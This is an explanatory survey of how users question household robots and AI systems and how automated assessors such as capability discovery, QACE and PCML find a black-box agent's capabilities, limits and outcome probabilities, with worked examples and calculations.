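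### What people ask a household robot

The best evidence on this comes from *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 100 people watched short videos of robots doing housework and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, participants wrote down questions for the robot, first about what they had just seen and then about its task and behaviour more generally. Everyone had to write something, so shyness could hardly have affected the result. The researchers kept 1,893 questions, about 19 per person, and sorted them by hand.

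About one question in eight (12.6%) concerned the robot's abilities, more than the share that asked why it had done something (9.8%). People are clearly curious about what a new robot can do. The detail is less encouraging:

| What the participant wanted to know | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot can do some other task | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" | 129 |
| What it would do if something went wrong or changed | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | 77 |
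| Whether it can do the same task differently | "Can you do that faster?" | 63 |
| How it makes sure that it gets things right | "How do you detect and correct mistakes during folding?" | 37 |
| What it can do in general | "What other kind of chores can you help me with?" | 31 |
| Where its abilities stop | what would be too heavy or too far away | 17 |

When participants asked about ability, they mostly asked whether the robot could do a particular chore. Only 17 questions, less than 1% of all questions, were about the limits of its abilities, so at least 83 of the 100 participants never asked about them. Even counting all 118 questions about potential problems and how the robot would deal with them, the share is only about 7%.

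The people who did ask about potential problems thought it important that a robot could answer, giving these questions an adjusted average importance of 4.01 out of 5. That was the highest of the twelve categories, compared with 3.58 for why-questions. But participants rated only the questions they had written themselves, so we can only guess whether people who didn't think of these questions would also find them important.

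Explicit foils were rare too. Participants named an alternative in 28% of their why-questions, or roughly 3% of all their questions. A method that requires the user to state a foil would rarely have applied.

The instructions may explain some of this. The first instruction called for questions that would make the robot explain its behaviour in the scene, which steers people towards what happened rather than what might happen. The videos averaged about 35 seconds and came from public demonstrations, which tend to go well. Only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure, such as a broken plate. Someone who had just bought the robot, or whose plate it had just broken, might ask more searching questions.

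People's questions depended partly on what they saw. Questions about the details of the robot's actions made up 36% of the total after a written report but only 16% after a video. The videos prompted more questions about the robot's abilities. A list of completed actions seems to lead users to check the list.

### Knowing enough to ask

Miyake and Norman (1979) had students, some beginners and some trained beforehand, learn to use a computer text editor from either an easy manual or a hard one. The beginners asked more questions about the easy manual, while the trained students asked more about the hard one. The paper's title, *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, gives their explanation.

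Shyness can't explain why the beginners asked fewer questions about the hard manual, because they did ask when the material was easy. They apparently understood too little of the hard manual to see what they were missing. Some apparent hesitation with AI tools may have the same cause.

Wachowiak and colleagues found a similar difference in the household-robot study when they compared 76 participants who reported little experience with robots with 24 who reported more. The less experienced group spent 23.3% of their questions on details of what the robot had done, compared with 15.7% for the others, and asked about the state of the house three times as often. The experienced group spent a share of their questions on potential problems that was 4.6 percentage points larger. The experienced group was small and the comparison was exploratory, but the direction is what Miyake and Norman would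 predict.

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products and developed a bank of questions that users might ask, including what the system's limitations are and when it is likely to be wrong. The list is useful, but it mainly reflects what people in the industry think users need. The household-robot data suggest that users rarely ask about limitations or likely errors unprompted.

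Some people without AI training do ask good questions. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary systems that recommend drug doses or place students in computing courses. All fourteen said they would request information about the AI system. Together they described 12 kinds of information they would rely on and 60 actions they would take with it.

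People can ask questions that reveal an AI system's limits without knowing AI researchers' vocabulary. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know whether and how the system considered drug contraindications, but does not know terms such as "variable" or "parameter". This kind of question exposes a dangerous limit, and a doctor can ask it because medical practice has taught doctors which omissions harm patients.

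The interviews gave participants far more help than most users get. They lasted 72 minutes on average and used a realistic scenario with a mock-up of the screen, and three of the five teachers taught AI in some form. Still, the interviews suggest a narrower claim about non-experts, that people miss the important questions when they know neither the technology nor how the task tends to go wrong. This describes most people with a new household robot, but not a doctor with a dosing system.

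### Why a hidden limit prompts no question

People tend to ask "why?" when something surprises them and "what if?" when they can picture a situation. A hidden limit cannot surprise users until it causes a failure, and they may have no reason to picture the situation in which it would.

In an invented version of the Zelda-like game, the policy can defeat Ganon only while Link isn't carrying the key. On its own, the policy always defeats Ganon before picking up the key, so the user never sees it fail. The user might ask "Can Link defeat Ganon?", and the system would truthfully answer yes. To find the limit, the user would have to ask whether Link can defeat Ganon while carrying the key. The user has the vocabulary to ask this, but nothing on the screen suggests that the key affects the fight.

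A simple calculation shows how easily a series of sensible questions can miss such a condition. Suppose the condition holds in a fraction *p* of the situations that a user thinks of asking about, and the user asks about *n* of them, each chosen independently. The chance that every question misses it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, a user who asks ten questions has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of missing the condition. With nineteen questions, the average per person in the household-robot study, the chance is 68%. The user would need 35 questions for a better than even chance of finding it, and 149 for a 95% chance.

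Real users probably do worse than this. Their questions aren't independent, since someone who has just asked about folding a shirt is likely to ask about trousers next. Users may also differ widely around the 2% average. Suppose one user in ten raises the condition in a fifth of their questions, while the other nine never think of it. The average is still 2%, but after ten questions each, 91% of users remain unaware of the limit. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help those nine.

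The calculation assumes each question is about one particular situation. A general question such as "When does this go wrong?" could reveal the condition at once, if someone knows the answer.

### Can users learn by trying?

Perhaps users don't need to ask, because they can find out what a system does by using it. Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Actionable AI* with a game in which an AI controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Pairs of players had to steer the cart past a series of gates. One player could see the gates, while the other could move and resize two circles on the screen, which influenced the cart in ways nobody had explained. After half an hour, 14 of the 22 pairs were playing well, and 20 of the 22 players who controlled the circles had a working understanding of the system.

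That is impressive for people who had no explanation of the controller. But the game was a very good place to learn, because a fall set players back only a few seconds and everyone saw it happen. Unlike a real kitchen, the game also introduced hazards in order of difficulty, with slopes and wind at the second level and bumps at the third, so players never had to think of them.

In ordinary use, the condition that exposes a limit has to arise by chance. If it arises in 2% of jobs and a robot does ten jobs a day, there is about a 76% chance that it will arise within a week. The owner will then learn about the limit only if they see the robot fail. That may be acceptable when the result is a badly folded shirt, but not when the robot has left a pan on a lit stove.

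People also tend to test less thoroughly than they could. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people without AI expertise to improve the instructions of a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. Participants could experiment as much as they liked, at no risk, but they tried things as they occurred to them rather than systematically, and often generalized from a single success or failure. Language models have improved greatly since then, but there is no obvious reason to think people's testing habits have.

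Long use doesn't guarantee knowledge either. McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) surveyed owners of cars with driver-assistance technology for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Of those whose cars had blind-spot monitoring, about 80% did not know its limitations or wrongly believed, for example, that it could reliably detect cyclists, pedestrians or vehicles passing at high speed. Cars have changed since 2018, but the reason for these gaps is probably the same. A driver who still checks the mirror can avoid a cyclist without ever finding out that the sensor missed them.

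Chatbots can tell users about a limit when they reach it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined messages in which ChatGPT told undergraduates it couldn't do a task, for instance because it couldn't run code or look things up online. These messages stopped the task, and students who received them were less likely to come back. The study doesn't establish that the messages caused them to leave, but if they did, developers have a commercial reason to keep such messages rare. Either way, the students learned of the limit only after starting work that depended on it.

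### Would suggested questions be enough?

An interface could offer a list of questions to help users who are shy about asking or don't know what to ask, but much depends on who writes the list. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot whose users could type their own questions or choose from communal lists. The most popular choices were about social and personal development, such as how to care emotionally for elderly parents. Users chose what interested them, so a list based on popularity would leave out the same questions that people fail to think of themselves.

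Specialists could put "When does this go wrong?" at the top of their list of questions, but the system would still have to answer it well. About 9% of WaLLM's responses were unacceptable, and questions about its own design were among those it handled badly. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a robot can answer questions about its abilities only if it has a list of them or a model that predicts which tasks it can achieve. Without that information, a language model may confidently make up an answer, which leaves the user worse off than if they had never asked.

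Verma and colleagues note that the limits of systems with black-box policies are not always clear even to experts, so the developer may not know the answer either. A suggested question is therefore useful only after someone has tested the system or built a program that asks questions in the user's place. Users can still help with that testing. The doctors and teachers could not have specified an algorithm, but they could say what they wanted to do and what they would need to check first. A tester can use that information to decide which failures are worth looking for.

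## Capabilities: describing what a system can achieve

A testing program can test situations that users would never think of, but it needs a list of abilities to test. The Zelda-like game has no such list for Link, only five keys and a policy that presses them. Verma and colleagues therefore built a two-phase assessor. It first records the system's play and identifies the changes it causes, such as Ganon's defeat. It then runs further tests to find out when the system can cause each change and what else changes with it.

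### What the assessor needs

The assessor needs the running system, a simulator, and the user's predicates, along with a test for when each predicate is true. Verma and colleagues think requiring a simulator is reasonable because developers of game-playing programs, self-driving cars and factory robots already rely on simulators.

The system doesn't have to use the user's vocabulary. In the Zelda-like game, it receives the colour of each pixel, while the user's vocabulary has predicates such as "Ganon is at 5-3". The assessor translates pixels into predicates when it records the system's behaviour, and does the reverse when it sets up a test.

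The system has to attempt tasks. For each task, the assessor puts the game into a starting state, sets a target state, and checks whether the system reaches it. A search program looks for a route to the target, whereas a policy plays as it usually does and may never get there.

A complete list of capabilities could include many that a user doesn't care about. Users can therefore give the assessor a list of properties they care about, such as whether Ganon is alive.

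### Finding candidate capabilities

The recording phase has five steps:

1. The assessor gives the system random tasks, each with a start state and a target state, and records every detailed state that the system passes through. The result is a trace, which lists states but not keystrokes.
2. It translates each state in the trace into the user's predicates.
3. It deletes any description that is the same as the one before it.
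4. It treats each remaining change, from one description to the next, as a candidate capability.
5. It replaces particular objects with variables and merges candidates that then look the same.

In the invented example where Link starts in cell 1 and Ganon stands in cell 3, the trace has six detailed states but only two changes of description. One of them is Ganon's defeat. Suppose Link doesn't have the key at that point. The assessor can then record the following:

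| Predicate | Before | After | Effect | Precondition ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganon is alive | true | false | becomes false | "must be false" |
| Ganon is in cell 3 | true | false | becomes false | "must be false" |
| Link is next to Ganon | true | false | becomes false | "must be false" |
| Cell 3 is clear | false | true | becomes true | "must be true" |
| Link is in cell 2 | true | true | none seen | "must be false" |
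| Link has the key | false | false | none seen | "must be true" |

The last column follows from the system's success. If the system defeated Ganon while Link had no key, then having the key can't be a requirement. Either Link must *not* have the key, or the key doesn't matter. A single success therefore removes one of the three options for every predicate in the precondition.

To replace objects with variables, the assessor sorts the predicates in a fixed order and numbers each object when it first appears. In an example from the paper, the precondition is that Ganon is alive, Link is in cell 6, Ganon is in cell 5, and Link is next to Ganon. Ganon becomes object 1, Link object 2, cell 6 object 3, and cell 5 object 4. A victory anywhere else on the grid gives the same pattern, so the assessor treats all of these victories as one capability. An empty ten-by-ten grid has 360 ways to place Link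 and Ganon side by side, and without variables each could become a separate entry.

The assessor labels the merged capability only "c4". The name "defeat Ganon" is a person's summary of the capability's description. In the user study, participants chose such summaries from a list.

The description is still a draft. The table doesn't show whether Link has to be next to Ganon or just happened to be there. Effects can also be missing from the description, because a trace shows only what changed. If a cleaning robot always switches off the light when it finishes, a trace from a room that was already dark will show only the cleaning.

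### Questions that separate two descriptions

A black-box policy may contain no statement of its own preconditions, so the assessor has to choose a test and infer from the result whether defeating Ganon requires Link to be without the key.

The method for choosing tests comes from an earlier paper, *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019), which compares a grocery-delivery robot with a human courier. A customer could learn something important by asking the courier whether chilled food can travel in an ordinary bag in summer. For a robot, each of the program's questions consists of a start state and a sequence of actions. The robot carries out the sequence in a simulator, and the program records how many steps the robot completed and where it ended up.

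Most such questions are useless, because every description still under consideration predicts the same result. A distinguishing query is a question to which two candidate descriptions give different answers. If *Q*(*M*) is the outcome that description *M* predicts for the query *Q*, then *Q* distinguishes *M*₁ from *M*₂ when

*Q*(*M*₁) ≠ *Q*(*M*₂)

For example, the program may have two descriptions of how a robot loads a package onto a truck at a depot. Both require the truck to be at the depot, but only one requires the package to be there too. If the truck and package are both there, the descriptions predict the same result. If only the truck is there, one predicts that loading will work and the other that it will fail, so this is the situation to test.

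With longer sequences of actions, a distinguishing query can be hard to spot. The program finds one by turning the search into a planning problem. It runs both descriptions side by side, each with its own copy of the facts, and allows any action that at least one of them permits. The goal is to reach a point where only one description permits the next action or the two copies of the facts no longer match. An ordinary planner can look for a sequence that reaches this goal. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing query exists.

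If the robot completes the sequence, the program discards any description that predicted a different result. A failure is harder to interpret because the descriptions are still incomplete, and the robot may have failed for a reason that neither mentions. After a failure, the program looks for a state in which the failed action works. It then tests the predicates that differ between the two states, one at a time, to find out which ones matter.

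### Completing the description of "defeat Ganon"

The delivery robot's program starts with a list of action names, so it can tell the robot to "load truck". The Zelda-like policy has no command for c4, and the assessor can't replace c4 with a fixed sequence of keys because the right keys depend on the state. Verma and colleagues solve this by asking the system to reach states instead of carry out actions.

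For each predicate in the precondition or effect of each capability, the assessor writes three versions of the description. In a precondition, the predicate must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter. In an effect, it becomes true, becomes false, or stays as it was. The assessor picks two versions and finds a query that distinguishes them, made up of a start state and a sequence of capabilities. It then uses the draft descriptions to work out what should be true after each capability, which gives a series of waypoints. The assessor converts each waypoint into a detailed state and asks the system to get from each state to the next, stopping at the first failure.

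The paper illustrates this with the question of whether Ganon must be alive. The start state is a game with Ganon in it, and the target is the same game without him. The system reaches the target. That would be impossible if Ganon had to be dead already, so the assessor discards that version. (In practice it could skip this question, because the recorded victory had already ruled that version out.)

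Testing the key reveals more, because the trace doesn't show whether Link must not have the key or whether it doesn't matter. The assessor can put Link next to Ganon with the key in his hand and ask the system to reach the same state without Ganon. If the system succeeds, the key doesn't matter.

The test fails for the invented policy that can defeat Ganon only while Link isn't carrying the key. The start state differs from that of a known success only in the key, so the assessor can add "Link does not have the key" to the precondition. Users would have no reason to ask about this, but the assessor checks it because it goes through every predicate in the vocabulary, including "Link has the key".

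Asking only whether a system can reach a state can give a wrong picture of what a capability requires. Suppose the assessor is testing whether Link must be next to Ganon to defeat him, so it starts Link on the other side of the grid. A good player can walk over, defeat Ganon and walk back. The system would reach the target state, but only by using several capabilities, and the assessor could wrongly conclude that distance doesn't matter. The published description of c4 does require Link to be next to Ganon, but the algorithm as Verma and colleagues describe it has no explicit rule against such detours.

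### Why the number of questions stays manageable

For the Zelda-like game, the assessor found six capabilities: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key and opening the door. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the seven predicates as seven plain statements. Each can appear in the precondition and in the effect of each capability, which gives

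6 × 7 × 2 = 84 places

Each place has three options, so the number of possible descriptions is 3⁸⁴, or about 10⁴⁰. At a billion descriptions a second, checking them all would take more than 10²³ years. Verma and colleagues exclude descriptions in which a statement has the same sign in a capability's precondition and effect, since an effect that was already true is redundant. This leaves about 3 × 10³⁵ descriptions. The real number is larger because one predicate can apply to several objects. For instance, "clear" could refer to Link's cell or Ganon's.

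The program starts with an empty description and fills in one place at a time, instead of listing these descriptions. When it discards one of the three options for the first place, it also discards every complete description that contains that option, about 4 × 10³⁹ of them.

A combination lock with 84 dials and three positions on each dial has the same number of combinations. Trying them all is hopeless if the lock gives no feedback until every dial is right, but a thief needs at most three tries per dial if each one clicks in its correct position. A distinguishing query gives similar feedback on one part of a description at a time, because the two descriptions it compares differ in only one place.

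Three options can be paired in three ways, so 84 places require at most 84 × 3 = 252 pairwise comparisons, provided one option survives in each place. When two options always predict the same behaviour, no query can separate them, so the program keeps both.

The number of comparisons isn't the number of questions. Some comparisons need no new question because the program has stored an earlier answer, while a failed test can lead to several follow-ups. Verma and colleagues counted the questions in tests of the earlier method, which included ten standard planning problems and two simulated games that reported their states as images. The program had no access to the correct descriptions, which the researchers used to check its answers. These are some of the results:

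| Test | Actions | Places to fill | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistics | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban, from images | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors, from images | 2 | 40 | 252 |

In the first four tests, the program asked far fewer questions than there were places to fill. It was much less efficient in Doors, where 40 places allow for 120 comparisons but the program asked 252 questions (the match with the 252 above is a coincidence). Follow-up tests after failures are a likely reason. Even so, the program found the correct description in both image-based games.

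The researchers also compared their program with FAMA, which learns descriptions from recorded behaviour without asking questions. FAMA sometimes came close to the right answer sooner, but its accuracy rose and fell as it received more recordings, so it was hard to know when to stop. Coincidences were partly responsible. If a fact happens to be true every time an action works, a program that only observes may wrongly treat it as a requirement, while one that asks questions can make the fact false and try again. However, the comparison may have put FAMA at a disadvantage because its recordings were random and only three actions long.

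### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the assessor's description is consistent with the traces, meaning that whenever a trace contains a change from one description to another, some capability in the finished list accounts for it. They also prove that the list is as specific as the evidence allows. Adding another precondition or effect would make the list contradict the possible behaviour of at least one system that could have produced the same traces.

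Consistency alone would be a weak guarantee, because a description could fit everything in the traces and still fail in the next game. The researchers therefore also prove that each capability is realizable. This means that if a description *d* satisfies the precondition, then from every detailed state *s* in *f*⁻¹(*d*), the set of states that fit *d*, some sequence of primitive actions leads to a state that fits the stated result. For c4, Link can defeat Ganon whichever way he is facing at the start.

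The assessor can't test every detailed state, so the proof relies on local connectivity to extend results from the tested states to the others. An abstraction is locally connected if, for any two detailed states *s* and *s*′ with the same description, some sequence of primitive actions leads from *s* to *s*′. One success is therefore enough to cover every state with the same description as the one it started from. For example, if the assessor has seen Link defeat Ganon after starting out facing up, then a Link who starts out facing right can press W to face up and do the same.

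Realizability is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because the definition requires only that a suitable sequence of keys exists, not that the policy would press those keys. The difference doesn't matter for a program that searches exhaustively, because it will find the sequence. But a policy may get stuck in a state from which a better player could go on, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. This is a significant gap in a method meant to describe what a particular system can achieve, and not just what its keys allow.

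The last theorem is about completeness. If every change that the system can make has some chance of appearing in the random traces the assessor collects, then the probability that the assessor discovers every capability expressible in the user's words approaches 1 as the number of traces grows without limit.

The theorem doesn't give the number of traces needed. The earlier formula for users' questions, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also applies here. If a capability appears in 1% of traces, the assessor has about a 37% chance of missing it after 100 independent traces and needs 459 to bring the chance below 1%. A program can collect traces much faster than a person can ask questions, but a rare capability may still be absent from the list. The second phase won't add it merely by refining the others, because it tests candidates the assessor already has.

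All of these results depend on assumptions about the game and the vocabulary:

| Assumption | Meaning | An invented case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The same action in the same state always has the same result | Ganon sometimes survives a blow |
| Fully observable | The recorded state includes everything that affects the result | An invisible trap lies in Link's path |
| Stationary | The rules stay the same throughout | An update changes the game halfway through testing |
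| Expressible | The user's predicates are enough to state each capability's precondition and effect | Victory depends on Link's health, which no predicate mentions |
| Locally connected | The primitive actions can connect any two states with the same description | Link can't turn on the spot |

The format of the descriptions limits what they can express. A precondition is a list of requirements that must all hold, so it can't include "or". Bramblett and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must have a vacuum cleaner and be either charged or at its charger. Such a list can't express that rule. Their newer method allows any combination of "and", "or" and "not".

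### Tests on four games

Verma and colleagues tested capability discovery on four games from General Video Game AI, a collection of simple two-dimensional games that researchers use to compare game-playing programs. Each game is played on a grid and has its own vocabulary.

| Game | What the player must do | One of the user's predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Zelda | Defeat Ganon, get the key and leave by the door | Ganon is alive |
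| Cook-Me-Pasta | Cook the pasta, mix the tuna with sauce, then combine them; some ingredients may be behind a locked door | The pasta is cooked |
| Escape | Push blocks into holes to clear a path to the cheese | There is a hole at this location |
| Snowman | Carry three pieces to one cell, one at a time, and assemble them in order | This piece is in place |

For each game and grid size, the researchers generated a random layout and chose one of the user's properties as the goal. Obstacles filled a fifth of the cells in every game except Escape. A solution to that layout, not always the shortest, supplied the single trace used in the first phase, whereas the completeness theorem assumes an unlimited supply of traces.

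The researchers ran the assessor on the A* search programs and hand-written policies. For both kinds, it needed more questions on larger grids in all four games. It needed more questions for policies than for search programs in almost every case, because policies often failed to follow its waypoints. For instance, a policy that always fetches the key first might never pass through a state in which Ganon is defeated and the key is still on the ground.

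But each question took less time with a policy, because the policy only had to play from the start state, while A* had to run a new search through the possible states. The total time needed to assess a system depends on both the number of questions and the time each one takes, so a system that answers quickly isn't necessarily faster to assess.

These tests mainly measure how many questions the method needs and how long each one takes. The researchers rely on the theorems to show that the descriptions are correct. The earlier program's answers, by contrast, could be compared with known correct descriptions. A similar check on the four games would have been useful, especially for the policies, since realizability doesn't guarantee that a policy will take a route that exists.

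The tests also didn't include learned policies. The method treats a policy as a black box, so in principle it applies equally to a short script and a neural network. But a learned policy may behave well in familiar states and erratically in others, and the assessor deliberately creates unfamiliar states. The results from the four games don't show how well the method would work on such a policy.

The software was also not ready for ordinary users. Verma and colleagues warned that their published code was research code, mostly undocumented and "not yet ready for public delivery".

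### Methods that start with a list of capabilities

Other methods describe systems in terms of high-level actions, but most need to know those actions in advance. Verma and colleagues cite two examples. Madumal and others (2020) explain a policy using high-level actions that a person has supplied. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) start with a robot's predefined skills and learn symbols that describe when each skill works. Capability discovery instead starts with the user's symbols and uses them to find the system's skills.

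Verma, Karia and colleagues, in *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, describe the 2022 method as the first to discover a system's high-level capabilities as well as learn their descriptions. Three of them had worked on related methods that began with more information. Verma (2024), in *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems*, presents these as versions of a single assessment program. All of them use the running system, a simulator and the user's predicates, but they differ in what else they need:

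| Version | What else it needs | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| Question-asking program (the delivery robot) | Names of the system's actions | When each action works and what it changes |
| Differential assessment (the planetary rover) | An old description of the system and a few recent observations | What has changed since the old description |
| Assessment with chance outcomes (the café robot) | Names of the system's capabilities | When each capability works and how likely each result is |
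| Capability discovery (the Zelda-like game) | No names of capabilities | The capabilities themselves, when they work and what they change |

The café robot's commands are public, so needing their names isn't a problem. A customer who wants to know about "pick-item" can look up that entry. Ready-made names are also easier to understand than a label like "c4".

The keys of the Zelda-like game don't provide such a list, so someone would have to write one, and it would contain only the abilities that person thought of. It might include things the policy can't do. Testing the entries could correct those errors, but it wouldn't reveal which abilities are missing. A system that learns may also acquire abilities its developers never planned for.

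During discovery, the assessor can miss an ability that doesn't appear in its traces, even one a developer could have named immediately. It also can't separate two abilities that look the same in the user's vocabulary. If the vocabulary had no predicate for Ganon's position or for whether he is alive, his defeat might appear only as a cell becoming clear and Link no longer being next to something. That description could be accurate, but a reader would struggle to recognise it as a victory.

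## Safe limits and how a program can find them

The assessor's description of "defeat Ganon" has one precondition and one effect, which is accurate only if every fight ends the same way. Many systems are less predictable, so before relying on one, a person needs to know how often it succeeds and what else it may do along the way.

To define a safe limit exactly, the user first has to settle which results count as success (*G*), which are unacceptable (*U*), and how often each may happen. Let *p* be the lowest success rate the user will accept and *q* the highest acceptable rate of unacceptable results. A situation with description *d* is inside the safe limit if an attempt that starts there satisfies both conditions:

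P(*G* | *d*) ≥ *p* and P(*U* | *d*) ≤ *q*

The right values depend on the task. A success rate of 70% may be good enough for fetching a soda can but not for fetching medicine.

A situation can be outside the safe limit for three reasons:

- The system can't do the task. The invented Zelda policy, for example, never defeats Ganon while Link is carrying the key.
- The system does the task only some of the time. The café robot picks up an item in seven attempts out of ten.
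- The system does the task but also causes something the user would reject. In a driving problem that Verma and colleagues used in their 2023 tests, the car always reaches the next location but gets a flat tyre 80% of the time. Judged by its success rate alone, this car is perfect.

How much of this a precondition-and-effect description can express depends on whether it includes probabilities:

| Reason | Description with one fixed effect | Description with several possible effects and their probabilities |
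|---|---|---|
| Can't do the task | Yes, through the precondition | Yes, through the precondition |
| Does it only sometimes | No | Yes |
| Causes something unacceptable | Only if it happens every time and the vocabulary has a word for it | Yes, with how often it happens, if the vocabulary has a word for it |

Neither kind of description marks an effect as unacceptable. The list of effects includes both the flat tyre and the car's new location, so the user has to notice the flat tyre and object.

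### Testing a robot whose results vary

The 2023 method, called QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), learns descriptions that include probabilities. A fixed list of commands is a poor test when results vary, because if the robot fails to pick up a can, telling it to carry the can to the dishwasher is pointless. QACE instead gives the robot instructions that depend on what has happened so far. In one example, the robot starts at a table with a soda can, a plate and a bowl. If its arm is empty and an item is on the table, it should pick the item up. If it is holding an item but isn't at the dishwasher, it should go there, and once there it should put the item in.

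Verma and colleagues call this a policy-simulation query. It consists of a starting state, the conditional instructions, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps, and the number of times to repeat the run, which they set to five. The testing program writes the instructions, and the robot determines how to move its arm and wheels.

QACE learns which results are possible before it learns how likely they are. Probabilities can take any value, so infinitely many descriptions include them, but only finitely many descriptions leave them out. The program can narrow down this finite set with distinguishing queries, as the Zelda assessor does. For effects, it keeps every result that appears in any repeat.

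The probabilities then come from counting. If the robot has tried to pick up an item 50 times and lost its charge in 11 of those attempts, the estimated probability is 11/50, or 0.22.

Verma and colleagues calculate that each command runs at least 2 × (number of predicates) × (number of repeats) times, which makes 50 a realistic number for the café robot (2 × 5 × 5). With 50 runs, a true success rate of 70% would usually give an estimate between about 57% and 83%. A result that happens one time in ten would almost certainly appear at least once, but one that happens one time in a hundred has about a 60% chance of never appearing, and the description would then omit it. If that rare result is dangerous, such as spilling a hot drink on a customer, the program needs many more repeats.

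Verma and colleagues prove that the list of possible results is correct and complete if the learner's predicates match those that describe the robot's true behaviour. They also prove that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of repeats grows, if the results are identifiable, meaning that there is at least one state in which each result looks different from the others. For example, "loses its charge" and "nothing changes" would look the same in a robot that started with a flat battery.

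They tested QACE on the café robot and four other simulated systems: the car, a warehouse robot, an emergency responder and a lift controller. The program learned from one small problem with at most seven objects, and the test problems had twice as many. In all five settings, the average gap between the learned and true probabilities was close to zero. The researchers also compared QACE with GLIB, a program that explores by setting an agent distant goals, on every system except the café robot, whose software was incompatible with GLIB. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as the better version of GLIB to reach the accuracy at which that version levelled off.

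The four systems in that comparison come from standard planning problems, whose rules are already in the kind of format QACE learns. The café robot is a harder test because its detailed states are positions and angles. QACE did well there too, but the robot had only five predicates and four commands.

### What to tell the café's customers

Suppose a customer wants two items. The robot can't pick up one straight after the other, because "pick-item" requires an empty arm, so it has to put the first item down in between. If moving and putting things down always work, and each attempt is independent, the chance that both picks succeed first time is

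0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

The robot loses its charge on one of the two picks with probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34. In the remaining 17% of cases, nothing happens on one of the picks.

When nothing happens, the robot can try again. Its attempts at each item therefore end in either a successful pick or a flat battery, in the ratio 7 to 2, so it picks up one item with probability 7/9 (78%) and two with probability 49/81 (60%). The other 40% of the time, its battery runs out before it has picked up both.

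A useful description of what the robot can do would tell the customer that it needs an empty arm and some charge, that it has to be where the item is, that about one attempt in five leaves it without charge, and that it fetches two items without a problem only about half the time. "The robot can pick up items" would mislead the customer, and "it succeeds 70% of the time" is not much better, because it doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from one that stops the robot.

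Even this answer depends on the attempts being independent. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that errors in generative AI models are often systematic and depend on factors such as wording and context. A robot's errors can be systematic too. If seven in ten items in the café are cans and the rest are plates, a robot that always picks up cans but never plates also has a 70% success rate. A customer who wants two cans will get both, but one who wants a plate will never get it. The second customer needs to know that the robot never picks up plates, which the average doesn't show.

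### Agents that accept any request

QACE needs a list of commands, but an agent built on a language model may accept any request in words. PCML (Probabilistic Capability Model Learning), the newer method by Bramblett and colleagues, works without such a list. Like the Zelda assessor, it detects changes in the user's predicates. It treats each change as something the agent might be able to achieve on request, then has the agent try to achieve that change from many starting points.

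The result is a set of rules, each with a condition and possible outcomes. In the cleaning robot example, the robot needs a vacuum cleaner and must be either charged or at its charger. When this condition holds, the location ends up clean three times in four. The robot also ends up without charge three times in four, sometimes without having cleaned anything.

To decide what to test next, PCML keeps two descriptions of each capability. The pessimistic one covers only the situations the program has already observed. The optimistic one extends each rule to every situation that doesn't contradict it. In an invented example, an agent fetched a key when it started in the north-west quarter of a grid but failed when it started in the south-west. The pessimistic description doesn't cover the other two quarters, while the optimistic one allows either result there. The descriptions disagree about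 those quarters, so the next test should start in one of them.

Reaching such a situation may take several steps, so PCML plans its tests with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from programs that play board games. It tries out sequences of requests in imagination, uses both descriptions to predict the results, and looks for sequences where the predictions differ most. At each step it picks the request with the highest score:

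score = *Q* + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*Q* is the current estimate of how much disagreement the request leads to, *N* is how often the search has reached this situation, and *n* is how often it has chosen this request there. Suppose *N* is 100. A request with *Q* = 0.6 that the search has tried 50 times scores 1.03, while one with *Q* = 0.3 that it has tried only 5 times scores 1.66, so the search picks the less-tried request. Once the search has settled on a plan, the agent carries it out 25 times in the simulator, and PCML updates both descriptions.

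Every description that fits all the results so far lies between the pessimistic and the optimistic one. Bramblett and colleagues prove that when these two become identical and the agent has shown every result it can produce, the description is correct, provided the user's predicates can express the agent's true behaviour.

This guarantee requires a lot of testing. The pessimistic description covers only what the program has observed, so the two descriptions become identical only when the program has tested every capability in every situation the vocabulary can distinguish. Seven true-or-false statements allow up to 128 situations, and twenty allow more than a million. In the experiments, PCML stopped after 20 tests in a row without new information, or when time ran out. The theorem describes what enough testing would achieve, so it doesn't guarantee the descriptions PCML produced in these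 experiments.

### How accurate PCML is, and what it found

Nobody knows the true probabilities for an agent built on a language model, so Bramblett and colleagues ran each agent through a thousand further sequences of 10 to 30 requests and compared the results with PCML's predictions. The baseline was the same learning method with the same number of runs but randomly chosen tests. PCML's error was about 60% lower than the baseline's for agents in MiniGrid, a small world of doors, keys and lava, and in the cooking game Overcooked. It was only about 20% lower for SayCan, a robot that moves blocks on a table, because the robot behaved so erratically.

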